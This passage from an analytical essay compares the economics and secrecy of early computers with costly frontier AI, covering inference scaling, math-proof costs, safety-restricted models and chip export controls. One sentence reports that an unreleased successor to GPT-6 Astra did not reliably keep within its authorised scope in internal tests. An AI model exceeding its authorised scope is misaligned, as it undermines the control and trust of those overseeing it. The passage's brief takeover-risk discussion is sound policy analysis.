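All this assumes that the company sells access to its expensive model. It might do better to keep the model to itself and use its answers to train a cheaper one, as the writer Gwern argued in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. The post had argued that high running costs would stop a company from releasing a huge number of capable AIs at once, which made a sudden takeover less of a concern. Gwern replied that if a model costs 1,000 times too much to run, the company has a reason not to release it until training has brought the cost down.

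Something like this has worked in the game of Go. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in a loop:

1. The model plays against itself, looking many moves ahead before it chooses each one. This makes it play much better but costs far more computing, because each search runs the model thousands of times.
2. DeepMind trains the model to predict the result of the search without doing it.
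3. The improved model searches again, gets still better results, and the loop repeats.

After 40 days, the model reached a rating of 5,185 with search, far above any human player. Without search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. So the loop used a lot of compute to produce a model that could play at a professional level with little compute.

Every game of Go ends with a winner, which shows whether the model's search was any good. Mathematics and programming have a similar check, since a computer can verify a proof or run a program. Most other work has no such check, a difficulty that several people raised in the same discussion. The loop may therefore go much further in some subjects than in others.

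If Gwern is right, the early computer most like the first human-level AI is Colossus, not the Cray-1. Outsiders might not know that the AI existed, so they would not be waiting for its price to fall.

### What an open problem costs

A test from September 2026 gives some idea of what money could buy. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five leading models did on them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

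OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI tested before its release, solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money.

| Who tried | Spending | Problems solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI with GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at each problem | About $20,000 | 2 |
| Epoch AI with GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | Over $220,000 | 5 |
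| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | Unknown | 17 |

Spending eleven times as much solved two and a half times as many problems, and the average cost of a solved problem rose from $10,000 to $44,000. Yet no successful attempt cost more than $1,384, and one cost only $47. Most of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at problems the model never solved, and some went to solving the same problem again. Epoch AI warns that the extra attempts were not systematic, so they are a poor basis for predicting what another $200,000 would achieve.

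A university mathematician could easily have paid for any one of these solutions, but not for trying every problem to find out which ones the model could solve. A rich user's advantage is probably greatest here, and published prices don't show it. OpenAI announced ten other mathematical results in the summer of 2026, and Willison (2026) understood the company to be claiming a cost of less than $2,000 for each. He noted that it had not said how many problems it spent that much on without success.

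The last row of the table has a different explanation. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the 17 solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that October. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the model was unreleased, so nobody else could have used it to produce them. Epoch AI had tried and failed to solve at least 12 of the problems. OpenAI may have spent far more than Epoch AI, or its new model may just be better, but no outsider could have rented that model at any price.

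OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians everywhere got the results within weeks of the model finding them, but they couldn't put their own questions to the model. Similarly, every weather service could read about the first computer forecasts, made on ENIAC in 1950, but most waited years for a computer to make their own.

### Limits set by price and limits set for safety

Companies also restricted some models in 2026 because they considered them dangerous. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims the best results of any model in cybersecurity, among other fields. Because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, OpenAI had put it in the highest risk category of its safety rules. OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations in early September and planned to open it to paying subscribers within days, but the public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.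 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of the next version, which had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Subscribers therefore use a model with the same name as the testers' model, but cannot use it for the same things. India's weather service had a Cray on similar terms, and most other Indian scientists were not allowed to use it.

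A limit set by price weakens every year as computing gets cheaper, and a user who badly needs the system can pay for access, whereas a safety restriction lasts until the developer relaxes it or somebody else offers the same ability without it. The best open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind the leading models, so a company acting alone may not be able to keep a dangerous ability out of general use for much longer than a few months. It would also have to keep testing its rivals' models to know when its restriction had stopped working.

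Statistics on AI prices do not cover restricted abilities or unreleased models. In October 2026, for example, the most capable mathematical model had no price.

### Which lessons from the early machines still hold?

The fastest early computers mostly helped people who already had a method and the data to use it on. Colossus needed Tutte's statistical method and a supply of intercepted messages. GPT-6 Astra found its own proofs, so for some purposes AI can already provide the method. People still had to choose the problems, write them in a form a computer could check, and supply 476,000 mathematical papers for it to consult. Ord expects extra inference to help most where solutions are easy to check, which suggests that holders of human-level AI will gain first in areas such as software and mathematics. Data may matter for longer, because a human-level AI without access to a rival's messages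 has no more to work with than a human codebreaker without them.

The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that the pace of development often depends on something other than computing. France lost years because it lacked an idea, and computers could do little to supply it. Human-level AI might have come up with it. This is the biggest difference between such AI and the early computers, which replaced only one kind of labour, arithmetic. A system that can do most intellectual work could remove several bottlenecks at once.

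Human-level AI would not remove every bottleneck. The old Super design needed a kilogram of tritium, which would have taken reactors years to make however clever the designers were. In METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts, and thinking made up the rest. METR attributes this partly to how it had set up the agents. Managers can be a bottleneck too. Carayol's design for the French bomb sat almost unused for five months after he wrote it down, and an AI's advice could easily go unused too.

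The skills IBM gained from the SAGE programme stayed useful much longer than the air defences did. AI companies may gain even more from running expensive models, because they can train the next model on those models' answers. Customers who rent a model learn how to use it but not how to build one, but they can train their own model on its answers. Each sale of access therefore gives away part of the company's lead, which is another reason for it to keep its best model to itself.

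Secrecy also slowed wider use, although in the British case historians disagree about how much. Governments owned most of the early machines and did not want to sell Colossus or its methods, but most advanced AI belongs to companies that need customers. SAGE is the better comparison for AI, since IBM was selling core memory about a year after the Air Force's project first used it. Ord adds that small companies will find it easier to compete if companies use most of their computing for customers' tasks rather than for training. Secrets are hard to keep in an industry with many sellers.

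But private ownership makes one kind of secrecy easier. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he worried most about a company quietly deciding to spend a million times the usual inference on an important project, or its government asking it to do so. Such a project would need about as much computing as a million ordinary users, which a large company could provide without anybody outside noticing. He added that rules such as the European Union's AI Act mostly apply to models that companies release. Governments knew about the secret computers they owned, but today a government might not know what a company is doing in secret, which is why Ord wants companies to be required to disclose what their best internal models can do.

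### Can AI bring down its own cost?

Human-level AI might make its successors cheap, since designing better AI is intellectual work. Faster computers in the 1950s did not have this effect by themselves. If human-level AI did, the expensive period might be much shorter than past computer prices suggest, and whoever held it first would be the first to benefit.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, which would require each improvement to make the next one easier by enough to keep progress accelerating.

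Both findings can be true. If the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now takes none, while people do everything else at the old speed, the whole programme would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). That would be very valuable to a company, but it is not runaway growth. The speed of the change is more striking than the level. If the share reached 90 per cent, the programme would go ten times as fast by the same calculation, though a shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow the work long before then.

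METR concluded from the NanoGPT speedrun that agents working alone were not having a dramatic effect on progress there. It left open whether people working with agents, as most AI researchers now do, might achieve much more. It also could not rule out that the companies had trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are.

### AI chips and the lessons of CoCom

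Export controls on early computers usually delayed rivals more than they stopped them. The United States now restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In August 2026 Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter and assumed none of it would come from Chinese data centres, HotHardware reported. That assumption could reflect American restrictions, Chinese reluctance to rely on American chips, or both.

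If running AI is expensive, chip controls have more effect. A Chinese company can download an open-weight model for free, but it still needs chips to run it, and a shortage limits how many copies it can run. Even so, the controls would probably only cause a delay. Suppose they made computing four times as expensive in China, and the price of a given level of AI fell fivefold each year. Chinese users would then reach any particular price about ten months late (log 4 ÷ log 5 years). That would be a nuisance for most businesses, but it would matter far more if the leader could use those ten months to get permanently ahead, which depends on how strong the feedback in AI research becomes.

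Galeev and Sastry draw three lessons from CoCom for the chip controls:

1. Countries have to enforce controls together. A former head of the American export control office compared acting alone to "damming half the river". CoCom regularly brought the main technological powers to one table, and the United States has no equivalent arrangement for chips.
2. Governments have to know where the goods are. CoCom lost track of computers after they left the factory, and American officials today do not know where exported AI chips end up. Galeev and Sastry favour a register of chips, which Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird have proposed.
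3. CoCom was imperfect even under nearly ideal conditions. It began in a world already divided into two blocs and had decades to develop. Expectations for the present controls should be lower.

The third lesson is the most persuasive, because China is also in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was. It can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals that chip makers need, and its companies can sell to the rest of the world. It has recruited specialists from leading foreign chip firms, while the Soviet Union had very few such specialists. Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled chips wastefully, much as Soviet ministries competed for the same IBM computer, but the Chinese government is trying to coordinate them better.

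The second lesson becomes harder to apply if developers rely more on inference. Training works best with all the chips in one place, and a large data centre is fairly easy to find. Companies can spread inference over many sites, so small batches of smuggled chips would be more useful for inference than for training.

Renting chips makes their location less important. Galeev and Sastry list cloud services and data centres in countries such as Malaysia among the ways around the export controls, because a Chinese company can use chips there without importing them. When Goodman and his colleagues recommended remote access for foreign scientists in the early 1990s, they assumed that the owner would want to know who was using the machine. A ban on exporting chips is largely pointless if a cloud company doesn't check its customers, but a company that does check can deny them computing faster than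 customs officers can.
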